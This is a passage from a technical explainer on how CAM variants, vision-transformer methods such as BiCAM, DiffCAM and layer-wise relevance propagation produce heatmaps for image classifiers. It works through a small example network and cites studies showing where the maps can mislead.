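Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM resemble PDA, because they alter something and measure the effect on the output. Ablation-CAM removes one part and keeps the rest, as PDA does, while Score-CAM does the reverse, as contextual PDA does. But PDA measures an effect for every patch, while these methods measure one effect for a whole feature map, so the shape of the heatmap still comes from the activations.

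In the small classifier, the rescaled feature maps are (0, 1) for f1 and (1, 0) for f2, so Score-CAM runs the network on the strips (0, 0, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 0). Class A scores 3 and 4 on these strips, and class B scores 3 and 0. Both classes score 0 on a black strip. For Ablation-CAM, removing f1 lowers A's score from 7 to 2, and removing f2 lowers it to 5. The table shows the maps.

| Method | Weights for A | Map for A | Weights for B | Map for B |
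|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM | 1, 1 | (4, 3) | 1, −1 | (0, 3) |
| Score-CAM | 0.27, 0.73 | (2, 0.81) | 0.95, 0.05 | (2, 2.86) |
| Ablation-CAM | 5/7, 2/7 | (2, 2.14) | 5/3, −2/3 | (2, 5) |

The left position contributes nothing to class B's score, but Score-CAM gives it a value of 2. The edge filter f2 counts against B, but the softmax turns its weight into a small positive number, so it can no longer cancel the brightness. When the activations are positive, as they usually are, a Score-CAM map cannot show evidence against a class.

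For class A, Ablation-CAM ranks the right position first, although the left one contributes more to the score. Removing a feature map measures its total contribution, which already grows with the size of its activations. Multiplying by the activations then counts their size a second time, which favours the brightness filter f1.

Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM need more computation than Grad-CAM but less than PDA. On ResNet-50, Score-CAM needs about 2,000 forward passes, one for each final feature map. Ablation-CAM needs as many runs, but only through the layers after the feature maps. Ablation-CAM is also vulnerable to saturation, because if two feature maps can each support the prediction alone, both get a weight near 0.

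### Highlighting what the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these methods on a network in which part of the image is known to have no effect on the prediction. They modified VGG-16 so that its last feature maps have 14 × 14 positions, and permanently set to 0 all weights from the bottom nine rows of those maps to the first fully connected layer. The convolutional layers still respond to the bottom of the image, but those responses cannot reach the class scores. The receptive fields of the remaining rows extend downwards, but not into the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, so those 54 rows, or 24% of the image's area, have no influence on the prediction.

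The masked network still classified images reasonably well. After training on ImageNet, its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the mask. The researchers attribute the small drop in accuracy to most objects being near the centre.

They then made two sets of 100 pictures, one for each of 100 kinds of animal. Each picture has one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the invisible part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of the other, which avoids the seam.

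They measured the activity in the invisible part by squaring the map's values there, adding them up, taking the square root and dividing by the same quantity for the whole map. The table gives the average, multiplied by 100. A uniform map would score 49, because the square root of 54/224 is 0.49.

| Method | How it sets the weights | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EigenCAM | From the principal components of the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
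| Opti-CAM | By searching for the mask that maximises the class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | From positive gradients and higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | From gradients averaged in proportion to the activations | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM | From averaged gradients | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Ablation-CAM | By removing feature maps | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | By masking the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
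| HiResCAM | From a separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Only HiResCAM avoids this problem. The other methods apply one weight to a whole feature map, so they also multiply activations that the network does not use, as in the example with gradients (2, 0). Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM measure their weights by experiment, but they still apply each weight to every position. Large values have extra influence on the measure, so a score of 22.7 does not mean that the network does not use 22.7% of the highlighted area.

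Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about Grad-CAM for a simple network with random weights, whose final layer ignores the lower half of the feature maps. With more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not black, even in the ignored half. This is because random weights produce positive and negative sums equally often, and the ReLU keeps only the positive ones. Since the theorem assumes random weights, it provides little evidence about trained networks, and the experiment is better evidence.

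A network with a blind strip is artificial, but the same failure can occur in any network whose later layers treat positions differently, including those of Draelos and Carin. It cannot occur at the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, because global pooling gives every position the same weight. For such networks, the remaining risk is in the step from the feature maps to the image.

### Position in the map and place in the image

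Every CAM method assumes that a position in the last layer corresponds to the same place in the image, although the position's receptive field can cover a much larger area.

In VGG-16, neighbouring positions of the last convolutional layer are 16 pixels apart, but each has a receptive field 196 pixels wide. The width starts at one pixel. Each 3 × 3 filter adds twice the current spacing, and each pooling layer adds the current spacing and then doubles the spacing. The 13 convolutional layers therefore add 4 + 8 + 24 + 48 + 96 = 180 pixels, and the four pooling layers between them add 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15. For a position near the middle of a 224-pixel image, the receptive field covers 77% of the image, but the enlarged map assigns the position's value mainly to a square of 16 × 16 pixels.

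Pixels near the centre of a position's receptive field are connected to that position by more paths than pixels at the edge, so they usually influence it more. This may be why the maps often look right, although Zhang and Günther found positions that depended on distant parts of the image.

The small classifier avoids this problem because its two receptive fields do not overlap. If another convolutional layer replaced each activation with the sum of the activations at both positions, the feature maps would become (5, 5) and (2, 2), and the map for class A would be (7, 7). This map would split the edge filter's contribution equally between the two halves, although the only edge is on the left. It would still divide the score correctly among the positions of the last layer, so HiResCAM would give the same result.

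The masked VGG shows the same limitation on a real network. The five rows of positions that the classifier can use correspond to the top 80 rows of pixels, but their receptive fields extend down to row 170. As Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out, the enlarged HiResCAM map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the network's output. The map is therefore blank over more than a third of the image where the pixels may have affected the output. A blank region in a HiResCAM map means that the positions there contributed nothing, but the pixels beneath them may still have had an influence through the receptive fields of other positions.

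One can check a highlighted or blank region by replacing its pixels and running the network again, as PDA does. This takes a few extra passes for a single region and does not depend on receptive fields, but the replacement values still affect the result.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one by a token, a list of numbers, instead of computing convolutional feature maps. With patches of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. An extra class token collects information for the prediction. In each layer, or block, a mechanism called attention updates every token with a weighted average of value vectors computed from all the tokens. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

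Grad-CAM can treat the patch tokens as feature maps if they are arranged in a grid. But when a network classifies from the class token alone, applying Grad-CAM to the final tokens gives a blank map, because the score does not depend on the final patch tokens and their gradients are 0. A useful map must be computed at or before the last attention step, where information still passes from the patches to the class token.

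Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, do this with a method called BiCAM:

1. In each of the last two thirds of the blocks, record how much attention the class token pays to each patch, and the patch's value vector.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the class token's attention output.
3. For each patch, multiply the value vector by the gradient, add up the products and multiply the sum by the attention weight.
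4. Add the results over all heads and blocks, arrange them in a grid and enlarge it.

The third step works much like HiResCAM. The class token's output o is the sum of the value vectors v_j multiplied by their attention weights a_j. If g is the gradient, then

g·o = Σ_j a_j (g·v_j),

so each patch receives its own share of the sum. BiCAM uses no ReLU and keeps negative shares. In a picture with an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the map for "zebra" reversed the signs.

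BiCAM also softens the attention weights by dividing the attention scores by 2 before their softmax, which changes the patches' shares. Suppose two patches have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of g·v_j of 2 and −4. Their shares are 1.5 and −1, for a total of 0.5. Softening changes the weights to 0.63 and 0.37 and the shares to 1.27 and −1.46, so the total becomes negative. Su and Luo chose 2 because it located objects best, although stronger softening did better in their deletion test.

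A negative value means only that a tiny change in that direction would lower the class score, not that removing the patch would raise it. The assumption that each token represents its own patch is also weaker than the corresponding assumption in a convolutional network, because attention can bring information from any patch to any other as early as the first block. In later blocks, a token may carry as much information about the rest of the image as about its own patch.

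The procedure needs changes for other designs. For Swin, a transformer that pools its tokens instead of using a class token, it must use the pooled output and the last two stages of the network. The earlier methods AG-CAM and CDAM also combine attention with class gradients, but CDAM does so only in the final block.

### Weights from a reference group

*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets the weights without using the class score, basing them instead on how an image differs from a chosen group of other images. In the paper's example, a classifier uses reading and writing marks to predict whether students pass a language test, and relies mostly on writing. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passes. Gradient weights emphasise writing, but the main difference between this student and those who pass is in reading.

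DiffCAM pools the feature maps of the image into a vector z and does the same for each reference image. If μ is the average of the reference vectors and V is a matrix that measures their spread around it, the weights are

w = V⁻¹ (z − μ).

A feature gets a large weight if it differs strongly between the image and the reference group but varies little within the group. The map is the sum of the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight. Li and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of V to keep its inverse stable.

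For the small classifier, take the reference strips (1, 0, 0, 1), (2, 1, 1, 2), (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 1, 1). Their pooled features (F1, F2) are (2, 1), (6, 1), (4, 0) and (4, 2), with an average of (4, 1). The squared deviations add up to 8 for brightness and 2 for edges, and the two features do not vary together. The original strip has the pooled features (5, 2) and exceeds the average by 1 in both. Its weights are therefore 1/8 and 1/2, and its map is

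(1/8)·(2, 3) + (1/2)·(2, 0) = (1.25, 0.375).

CAM's map for class A is (4, 3), so its two values are much closer. DiffCAM gives the left position a much higher value than the right because edges vary less than brightness in this reference group. A different group would give a different map of the same image.

This allows several kinds of comparison. For a general explanation, Li and colleagues compare an image with all other classes, or on ImageNet with the averages of the 100 most similar classes. Comparing a handwritten 9 with the zeros highlights its lower part, which distinguishes it from a 0. Comparing a misclassified 0 with other zeros highlights unusual features such as a break in the loop.

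DiffCAM also works for transformers if one arranges their patch tokens in a grid. Because it doesn't use the class score, it works for networks trained without class labels too, but is less suitable for explaining a particular decision. A feature that is unusual in the reference group could dominate the DiffCAM map even if the final layer gave it a weight of 0. Li and colleagues assume that a linear classifier follows the final features, and leave other designs to future work.

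## Computing a relevance propagation map

CAM divides the class score exactly among the positions of the last convolutional layer, then enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. LRP continues the division back through the convolutional layers, so every pixel gets its own share. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as a generalization of how a linear model can be explained. In a linear model, each input contributes its value times its weight, and LRP applies this idea layer by layer.

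### Dividing the score

Let a_i be the activation of neuron i and w_ij the weight of its connection to neuron j in the next layer. Neuron i then contributes z_ij = a_i · w_ij to neuron j. The procedure is:

1. Run the network on the image and keep all activations.
2. Choose a class and set the relevance of its output to the class score, before the softmax. Set the relevance of all other outputs to 0.
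3. Divide the relevance R_j of each neuron j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. Input i receives (z_ij / Σ_h z_hj) · R_j, where the sum runs over all inputs h of neuron j.
4. Add up everything that neuron i receives from the layer above to get its relevance R_i.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each lower layer, down to the pixels.

The formula in step 3 is the basic propagation rule, also known as LRP-0 or LRP-z. Convolutions and sum pooling need no special treatment because they are weighted sums too. Bach and colleagues point out that once R_j is known, its division among the inputs does not depend on the activation function, so LRP also works with activation functions that have no derivative.

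The table follows the scores of the small classifier down to the pixels of the strip (2, 0, 1, 2).

| Layer | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| Class score | 7 | 3 |
| Pooled features F1, F2 | 5, 2 | 5, −2 |
| f1 left, f1 right, f2 left, f2 right | 2, 3, 2, 0 | 2, 3, −2, 0 |
| Pixels 1 to 4 | 4, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 2 |

The LRP map is (4, 0, 1, 2) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 2) for class B. Pixel 1 receives 2 from the brightness filter for both classes. The edge filter adds 2 for A but subtracts 2 for B, which cancels the brightness filter's share. Pixel 2 gets 0 because it is black and contributes 0 to every filter.

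### Conservation and biases

Every row of the table adds up to the class score, as conservation requires. A rule can satisfy conservation and still be misleading. Bach and colleagues give the example of a rule that divides relevance in proportion to the absolute values of the contributions. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 6 and −4 and has a relevance of 2. This rule would give its inputs 1.2 and 0.8, as if both had supported the neuron. The basic rule gives them 6 and −4, which also add up to 2 but preserve the signs of the contributions.

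Biases complicate conservation because they belong to no pixel. If a score of 6 consists of contributions of 3 and 1 and a bias of 2, there are three ways to proceed:

- The bias keeps its share. The inputs get 3 and 1, and the map adds up to 4.
- The inputs split the bias equally. They get 4 and 2, which restores the total of 6 but credits them with something they did not cause.
- The rule leaves the bias out of the denominator. The inputs get 4.5 and 1.5, so the larger contribution also absorbs more of the bias.

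Comparing the sum of a finished map with the class score is a useful check. A large gap means that biases or a rule that absorbs relevance account for much of the score, or that the software contains an error.

### The basic rule is gradient times input

On a ReLU network without biases, the basic rule gives each pixel its value multiplied by the gradient of the class score. To see why, let g_j be the gradient of the score with respect to activation a_j. At the output, the gradient is 1 and the relevance is the score itself, so R_j = a_j · g_j. If this holds for one layer, the basic rule gives the layer below

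R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · a_j · g_j,

where z_j is the sum of all contributions to neuron j. For an active neuron, a_j equals z_j, and the two cancel. An inactive neuron has no relevance and adds nothing to the sum, just as its ReLU blocks the gradient. What remains is a_i times the sum of w_ij · g_j over the active neurons, and backpropagation computes exactly this sum as the gradient g_i. The relation therefore holds in every layer down to the pixels.

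In the small classifier, the gradient of class A's score is (2, 0, 1, 1). Multiplying it by the pixels (2, 0, 1, 2) gives (4, 0, 1, 2) again. For class B, the gradient is (0, 2, 1, 1) and the product is (0, 0, 1, 2). Pixel 2 has the largest gradient for class B but no relevance, because its value is 0. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) extends the equality to networks with max pooling.

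This result means that, on a plain ReLU network, any advantage of LRP over gradient times input must come from rules other than the basic one. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee, Smith-Halverson and Millan Arias, 2025) recommends LRP partly because gradients can be noisy and can vanish through saturation, but the basic rule has the same weaknesses on such a network. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) adds that the original argument for multiplying the gradient by the input was not strong.

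### Epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta

The basic rule can split a small relevance into large shares of opposite sign. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 2 can pass on shares of 6 and −4. Over many layers, such shares give neighbouring pixels strong values of opposite sign, which makes the map look noisy.

The epsilon rule adds a small number to the denominator:

R_(i←j) = z_ij / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) · R_j.

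Here R_(i←j) is the share that input i receives from neuron j. The rule preserves the signs and proportions of the shares but absorbs part of the relevance. With ε = 1, a neuron whose contributions add up to 2 passes on two thirds of its relevance, while one with a total of 20 passes on 95%. Neurons with weak or conflicting inputs therefore contribute less to the map, which reduces noise, but total relevance is not conserved. A very small ε only prevents division by zero.

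The gamma rule strengthens positive weights by replacing each weight w_ij with w_ij + γ · max(0, w_ij) in both the numerator and the denominator. If the activations are not negative, this multiplies the positive contributions by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones unchanged. Negative evidence stays in the map but has less influence as γ grows.

The alpha-beta rule divides positive and negative contributions separately. If z⁺ denotes the positive contributions and z⁻ the negative ones, the rule is

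R_(i←j) = (α · z⁺_ij / Σ_h z⁺_hj − β · z⁻_ij / Σ_h z⁻_hj) · R_j, with α − β = 1.

Some papers put a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their β is the negative of the β used here. The most common settings are α = 2, β = 1 and α = 1, β = 0. The second setting, also called the z⁺ rule, ignores negative contributions.

The table applies the rules to the neuron with contributions of 6 and −4 and a relevance of 2.

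| Rule | First input | Second input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 4 | −2.67 | 1.33 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The setting α = 2, β = 1 keeps the shares within fixed limits, but it can exaggerate weak evidence. If the second contribution were −0.01 instead of −4, a neuron with a relevance of 2 would still assign that input a relevance of −2. The formula also preserves total relevance only if a neuron has both positive and negative contributions. If all contributions were positive, it would double the relevance, so software must handle this case separately.

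For class A in the small classifier, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives the same map as the basic rule, because no contribution on the way to A is negative. For class B, it leaves out the edge filter's contribution of −2 and assigns all 3 points to brightness, which changes the map from (0, 0, 1, 2) to (1.2, 0, 0.6, 1.2). Pixel 1 now looks as important for B as pixel 4, although pixel 1's effects on B's score cancel.

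### The pixel layer

Activations after a ReLU are never negative, but pixel values can be, depending on how the software scales them. Black is 0 on one scale and negative on another. This matters because the basic rule assigns no relevance to a pixel with the value 0. In one experiment with MNIST digits, Bach and colleagues rescaled the pixels to run from −1 to 1 so that both the ink and the empty background could provide evidence.

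Another solution is a separate rule for the lowest layer. The z^B rule measures each pixel's contribution from the least favourable value it could have. If l is the lowest possible pixel value and h the highest, it replaces z_ij with

x_i · w_ij − l · max(0, w_ij) − h · min(0, w_ij).

In the small classifier, l = 0 and h = 2. The edge filter has weights 1 and −1. At the left position, this expression gives 2 for pixel 1 and 0 + 2 = 2 for pixel 2, so the two pixels share the filter's relevance equally. With the basic rule in the upper layers, the map for class A becomes (3, 1, 1, 2), and the map for class B becomes (1, −1, 1, 2). The maps still sum to 7 and 3, respectively. Pixel 2 now counts for A and against B, because its darkness completes the edge.

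The w² rule, which can be used when the inputs have no upper or lower limit, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. It does not use the pixel values, so a filter always spreads its relevance in the same pattern.

### Choosing rules by layer

Users often combine several rules in one network. A common combination is the basic or epsilon rule for the fully connected layers near the output, the gamma or alpha-beta rule for the convolutional layers, and the z^B rule for the pixels. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* follows this pattern, with ε = 1 in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule below it. TU Berlin (2019) provides a tutorial on implementing LRP for an MNIST network and VGG-16.

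Near the output, negative contributions help to distinguish one class from another, so the rule should keep them. In the convolutional layers, many small contributions of opposite sign produce noise, so a rule that favours positive ones gives a cleaner map, though not necessarily a more faithful one. Anyone who publishes an LRP map should state the rule and its parameters for every layer.

### The Taylor justification

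Conservation allows many rules, so researchers have looked for a principle that would select one. Bach and colleagues considered a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by a weighted sum. If the class score f is 0 at a reference image x0, then

f(x) ≈ Σ_i g_i(x0) · (x_i − x0_i),

where g_i(x0) is the gradient at the reference image. Each term is the contribution of one pixel. The reference image, or root point, should lie close to x, because the approximation gets worse with distance.

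The map depends on the choice of root point. For a handwritten 7, Bach and colleagues used a blank image, and the horizontal bar at the top stood out. For a 2, they used the most similar 6, and the map highlighted the differences between the two digits, including the place where the 2 lacks the left arc of a 6. Finding a good root point for a photograph is harder, since the nearest image with a score of 0 may look nothing like a natural image.

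Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2017, expands each neuron separately around a root point, where the neuron's total is 0. For the earlier neuron with contributions of 6 and −4, setting both contributions to 0 gives one root point, and the changes are 6 and −4, as in the basic rule. Lowering only the first contribution, from 6 to 4, gives another, and the changes are 2 and 0, as in the alpha-beta rule with β = 0, also called the z⁺ rule. The second root point is closer to the actual activations, which gives the z⁺ rule a theoretical justification.

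The root point in this argument may have activations that no image could produce. The derivation must also assume that a neuron's relevance is roughly proportional to its activation, even though the layers above may respond differently when that activation changes. Choosing the root point amounts to choosing the rule, so the theory does not determine which rule to use. Bach and colleagues define LRP without this theory, and LRP requires no reference image.

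### Maps of digits and shapes

Maps of digits show how LRP marks negative evidence. Bach and colleagues trained a network that recognised 98.25% of the MNIST test digits. For a picture of a 2, the lower part of the digit was evidence for both "2" and "6", but the upper arc was strong evidence against "6", and the score for "6" was negative overall. A map limited to positive values would have shown only the lower part for "6" and left out the evidence that led the network to reject that class.

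Bach and colleagues also applied LRP to an older type of classifier that counts local patterns in an image. They trained one to detect polygons in pictures that could also contain circles, using a single label per picture. The map was positive near polygons, weakly negative near circles and close to zero elsewhere. The positive areas extended beyond the polygons' outlines because the classifier's patterns were up to 36 pixels wide. In photographs of aeroplanes, another such classifier seemed to use blue sky as evidence for the class and consistently treated the tail as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues chose these photographs as illustrations, so the maps suggest what the classifier used but not how often.

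### When every class gets nearly the same map

Sixt and colleagues found that several propagation rules produce almost the same map no matter which class they are used to explain. On VGG-16, they used the alpha-beta rule with β = 0 to explain the outputs for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture. After rescaling, the two maps were nearly identical.

When a rule ignores negative contributions, each layer redistributes relevance using a matrix with no negative entries. Repeating this averages the relevance, so the results for different classes can become more alike. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes ¾ of its relevance to the first input and ¼ to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. If one class starts with relevances of (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), these become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75) after one layer, and (0.625, 0.375) and (0.375,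 0.625) after two. The difference halves in every layer, so after ten layers both are about (0.5, 0.5).

Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector. Different starting relevances therefore produce the same pattern at different strengths, and rescaling the colours removes that difference.

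Negative shares can keep the difference between the two classes from shrinking. If each neuron passed on 1.5 and −0.5 of its relevance instead of ¾ and ¼, the difference would double in every layer instead of halving, but this growth can also make a map noisy.

They tested the mechanism on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network, using 200 images. They started with random relevances in a high layer, propagated them downwards and measured the cosine similarity between the results. A similarity of 1 means that two patterns differ only in strength. The table summarises their findings for LRP.

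| Propagation rule | Does the map converge to one pattern? |
|---|---|
| Basic | No, because it is equivalent to gradient times input |
| α = 1, β = 0 | Yes, and among the fastest of all methods tested |
| α = 2, β = 1 | Yes, to a similarity of at least 0.99 |
| α = 5, β = 4 | Considerably on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 |
| Basic in dense layers, alpha-beta in convolutional layers | Yes, starting where the alpha-beta rule begins |

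Deep Taylor decomposition converges too, since it uses the z⁺ rule after every ReLU and non-negative rules for the pixels. The study did not test the gamma rule, which keeps negative shares when γ is small but approaches the z⁺ rule as γ grows. A very large γ should therefore cause the same convergence.

The common practice of mixing rules only partly solves the problem. On VGG-16, the basic rule in the dense layers could still change the strength of whole regions of the map, but not which details stood out within a region. On ResNet-50, even this effect on regions largely disappeared, because global pooling treats all positions alike and the last 3 × 3 filters mix much of the small 7 × 7 grid.

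The effect already appears in the small classifier. The maps for A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.49 under the basic rule and 0.95 with α = 1, β = 0, although only the top layer contains a negative contribution that the latter rule discards.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that researchers overlooked the problem because standard datasets mostly contain one object per picture, so nobody compared maps for two objects. A map that always highlights the main object looks right in such pictures. They concede that the problem may not matter for every use, for example when local damage anywhere in a brain scan indicates the same disease. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information that the network used in its decision, not a score for each pixel. Even on this reading, a map that stays the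 same for every class cannot explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Contrastive maps

Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed contrastive LRP (CLRP) in 2018. It computes one map for the chosen class and another for all the other classes, divides each map by its own sum, subtracts the second from the first, and sets negative differences to 0.

With the z⁺ rule, the small classifier's maps are (4, 0, 1, 2) for A and (1.2, 0, 0.6, 1.2) for B. Dividing each map by its sum gives (0.57, 0, 0.14, 0.29) and (0.40, 0, 0.20, 0.40). The contrastive map for A is then (0.17, 0, 0, 0), which correctly singles out pixel 1. The contrastive map for B is (0, 0, 0.06, 0.11), so pixels 3 and 4 look like evidence for B over A, although they contribute the same 3 points to both scores. This happens only because 3 points are a larger share of B's score than of A's.

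Softmax-gradient LRP, which Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida proposed in 2019, builds the contrast into the starting relevances by setting them to the gradient of the chosen class's probability with respect to the class scores. For the chosen class c, this is p(c) · (1 − p(c)), and for any other class r it is −p(c) · p(r). The other classes are therefore weighted in proportion to their probabilities, whereas CLRP weights them by their scores. In the small classifier, A starts with 0.0177 and B with −0.0177. With only two classes and the z⁺ rule, the resulting map has the same pattern as CLRP's before clipping, including the misleading values for pixels 3 and 4.

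Subtracting the two basic-rule maps without dividing them first avoids this error. The result, (4, 0, 0, 0), adds up to S(A) − S(B) = 4 and assigns the whole difference to the pixel whose brightness forms the edge.

Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that contrastive methods make maps more sensitive to the class but argue that the convergence remains. If two maps are almost identical, their difference is the small remainder that convergence has not yet removed, and rescaling the colours can make this remainder look like strong evidence.

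### Residual connections

Many modern networks contain residual connections, which add the input of a block of layers to its output. LRP must divide the relevance of this sum between the block and the direct path. The basic rule can treat the addition as a weighted sum with weights of 1. If the two paths contribute values of 6 and −4 and the sum has a relevance of 2, the paths receive relevances of 6 and −4. Such opposing shares can become very large when the division is repeated over dozens of blocks.

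Lee and colleagues instead divide the relevance in proportion to absolute values, which gives 1.2 and 0.8. This keeps the shares small and conserves their sum. But Bach and colleagues used the same kind of division as a cautionary example, and it hides that one path worked against the other.

*Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that handle the direct path with a fixed rule. Its method, GradSkip, splits relevance between the direct path and the attention layer separately for each image. It multiplies the activations before and after a block by the gradient and compares the total sizes of the products. If the totals are 1 and 3, a quarter of the relevance takes the direct path and three quarters go through the attention layer.

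Buratti and colleagues argue that a block may leave some patches almost unchanged while transforming others. But their formula sums over all patches before computing the split, so every patch in a layer gets the same fraction. GradSkip also starts from absolute values and uses non-negative weights, so its maps cannot show evidence against a class.

### Attention layers

The ordinary rules assume fixed weights. A transformer computes the attention weights for its value vectors separately for each image, so some of the relevance may belong to these weights too. BiCAM avoids dividing the relevance by assigning all of it to the value vectors.

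For an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the product is 2. Gradient times input would assign 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, which breaks conservation. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) assigns half to each factor, in this case 1. It then propagates the attention weight's share through the softmax that produced the weight, using a separate rule derived from a Taylor expansion.

Transformers also contain normalization layers, which rescale each token. The AttnLRP toolkit's page on PyPI, the Python software repository, shows the epsilon rule for linear layers and an identity rule for normalization layers. The identity rule passes relevance through unchanged, conserving it by ignoring how each value affects the common scale of its token.

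### Software for any network

Traditional LRP software needs a rule for each type of layer, so a new architecture can require new code. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports that an earlier implementation took about 4,000 lines to support just a few types of network. Its replacement, LRP-Flex, is about a tenth as long. It changes how gradients pass through each ReLU and uses standard backpropagation software for the rest of the computation.

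DynamicLRP, which Lee and colleagues introduced in December 2025, has rules for 47 individual tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. It follows the record of operations that the software keeps for computing gradients, but this record lacks some of the values LRP needs. For example, the gradient of a sum does not depend on the values added, so the software discards them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues along the record until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, and then carries out the postponed steps.

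Lee and colleagues tested DynamicLRP's coverage on 15 models for images, language and sound. It had a rule for 31,464 of the 31,465 operations, and the exception was in a speech model. Coverage shows that relevance can pass through an operation, but doesn't measure how well the rule divides it. On Llama-3.2-1B, a language model, the specialised AttnLRP scored better than DynamicLRP in deletion tests.

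Lee and colleagues call DynamicLRP the first truly model-agnostic version of LRP. A similar claim was made for LRP-Flex almost two years earlier, but LRP-Flex relies on changing the ReLU, while DynamicLRP covers operations in networks of many other designs. The PyPI package *autoLRP* also works on individual operations and needs only a few lines of code. These tools make it easier to compute a map for a new network, but the user still has to check which rules they apply, because the default settings determine how negative evidence is treated in the map.

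## How the three methods are related

LRP works backward from the class score to the pixels, passing through the last convolutional layer, where CAM stops. On a CAM network, which ends in global pooling and one linear layer, the basic LRP rule gives exactly the CAM map at that layer. PDA works differently from both, but its values are close to LRP relevances when both methods use the same reference point.

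### CAM as the upper part of LRP

*Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* gives the class score of a CAM network as S(c) = Σ_k w_k^c F_k, where F_k is the pooled value of feature map k. LRP starts with a relevance of S(c) at the output. The pooled value F_k contributes w_k^c F_k to the score, so the basic rule gives it

R(F_k) = (w_k^c F_k / S(c)) · S(c) = w_k^c F_k.

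Sum pooling is a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. Position (x, y) of feature map k contributes f_k(x, y) to F_k and therefore receives

R_k(x, y) = (f_k(x, y) / F_k) · w_k^c F_k = w_k^c f_k(x, y).

Adding this up over the feature maps gives Σ_k w_k^c f_k(x, y), which is the class activation map M_c(x, y).

If F_k is 0, the fraction is undefined, but every activation in the feature map is then 0 after the ReLU, so CAM and LRP both assign 0. If the class score is exactly 0, the basic LRP rule fails at the first step, while CAM still works. Average pooling divides the LRP result by the number of positions. A bias in the final layer changes nothing as long as LRP assigns the bias its own share of the relevance.

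On a ReLU network without biases, LRP with the basic rule, stopped at the last convolutional layer, gives the same map as HiResCAM, even if several fully connected layers follow. The rule gives every activation a relevance equal to its value times its gradient, and HiResCAM sums the same products over the feature maps. The equality between LRP and CAM is a special case, since HiResCAM gives the CAM map on a CAM network.

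The equality does not hold under other propagation rules. The table shows the relevance at the two positions of the small classifier's last convolutional layer when the final layer and the pooling use the same rule.

| Rule | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rule, same as CAM | (4, 3) | (0, 3) |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | (2.63, 2.19) | (0.25, 1.88) |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (4, 3) | (0.75, 2.25) |
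| α = 1, β = 0 | (4, 3) | (1.2, 1.8) |

For class B, the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 ignores the edge filter's contribution of −2 and divides the 3 points in proportion to the brightness activations, 2 and 3. The left position then appears to supply 40% of the evidence for B, although its positive and negative contributions cancel.

Many LRP users apply the basic rule, or the epsilon rule with a very small ε, near the output and other rules in earlier layers. On a ResNet, which is a CAM network, the resulting LRP map starts exactly or almost exactly from the class activation map, and the other rules only determine how it spreads to the pixels.

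### From the last layer to the pixels

CAM assigns scores to pixels by enlarging its map to the size of the image. This assumes that each position in the map corresponds to the same position in the image, which Mucsányi and colleagues call "a huge leap of trust". LRP doesn't need this assumption because it calculates each pixel's relevance by working backwards through the network's layers.

In the small classifier, LRP divides the left position's 4 points into 4 and 0, and the right position's 3 points into 1 and 2. With the z^B rule at the pixels, it divides the left position's points into 3 and 1 instead. Both maps are consistent with CAM, which determines only the total for each half of the strip. LRP gives more detail than CAM, but the division within each half depends on which propagation rule is chosen.

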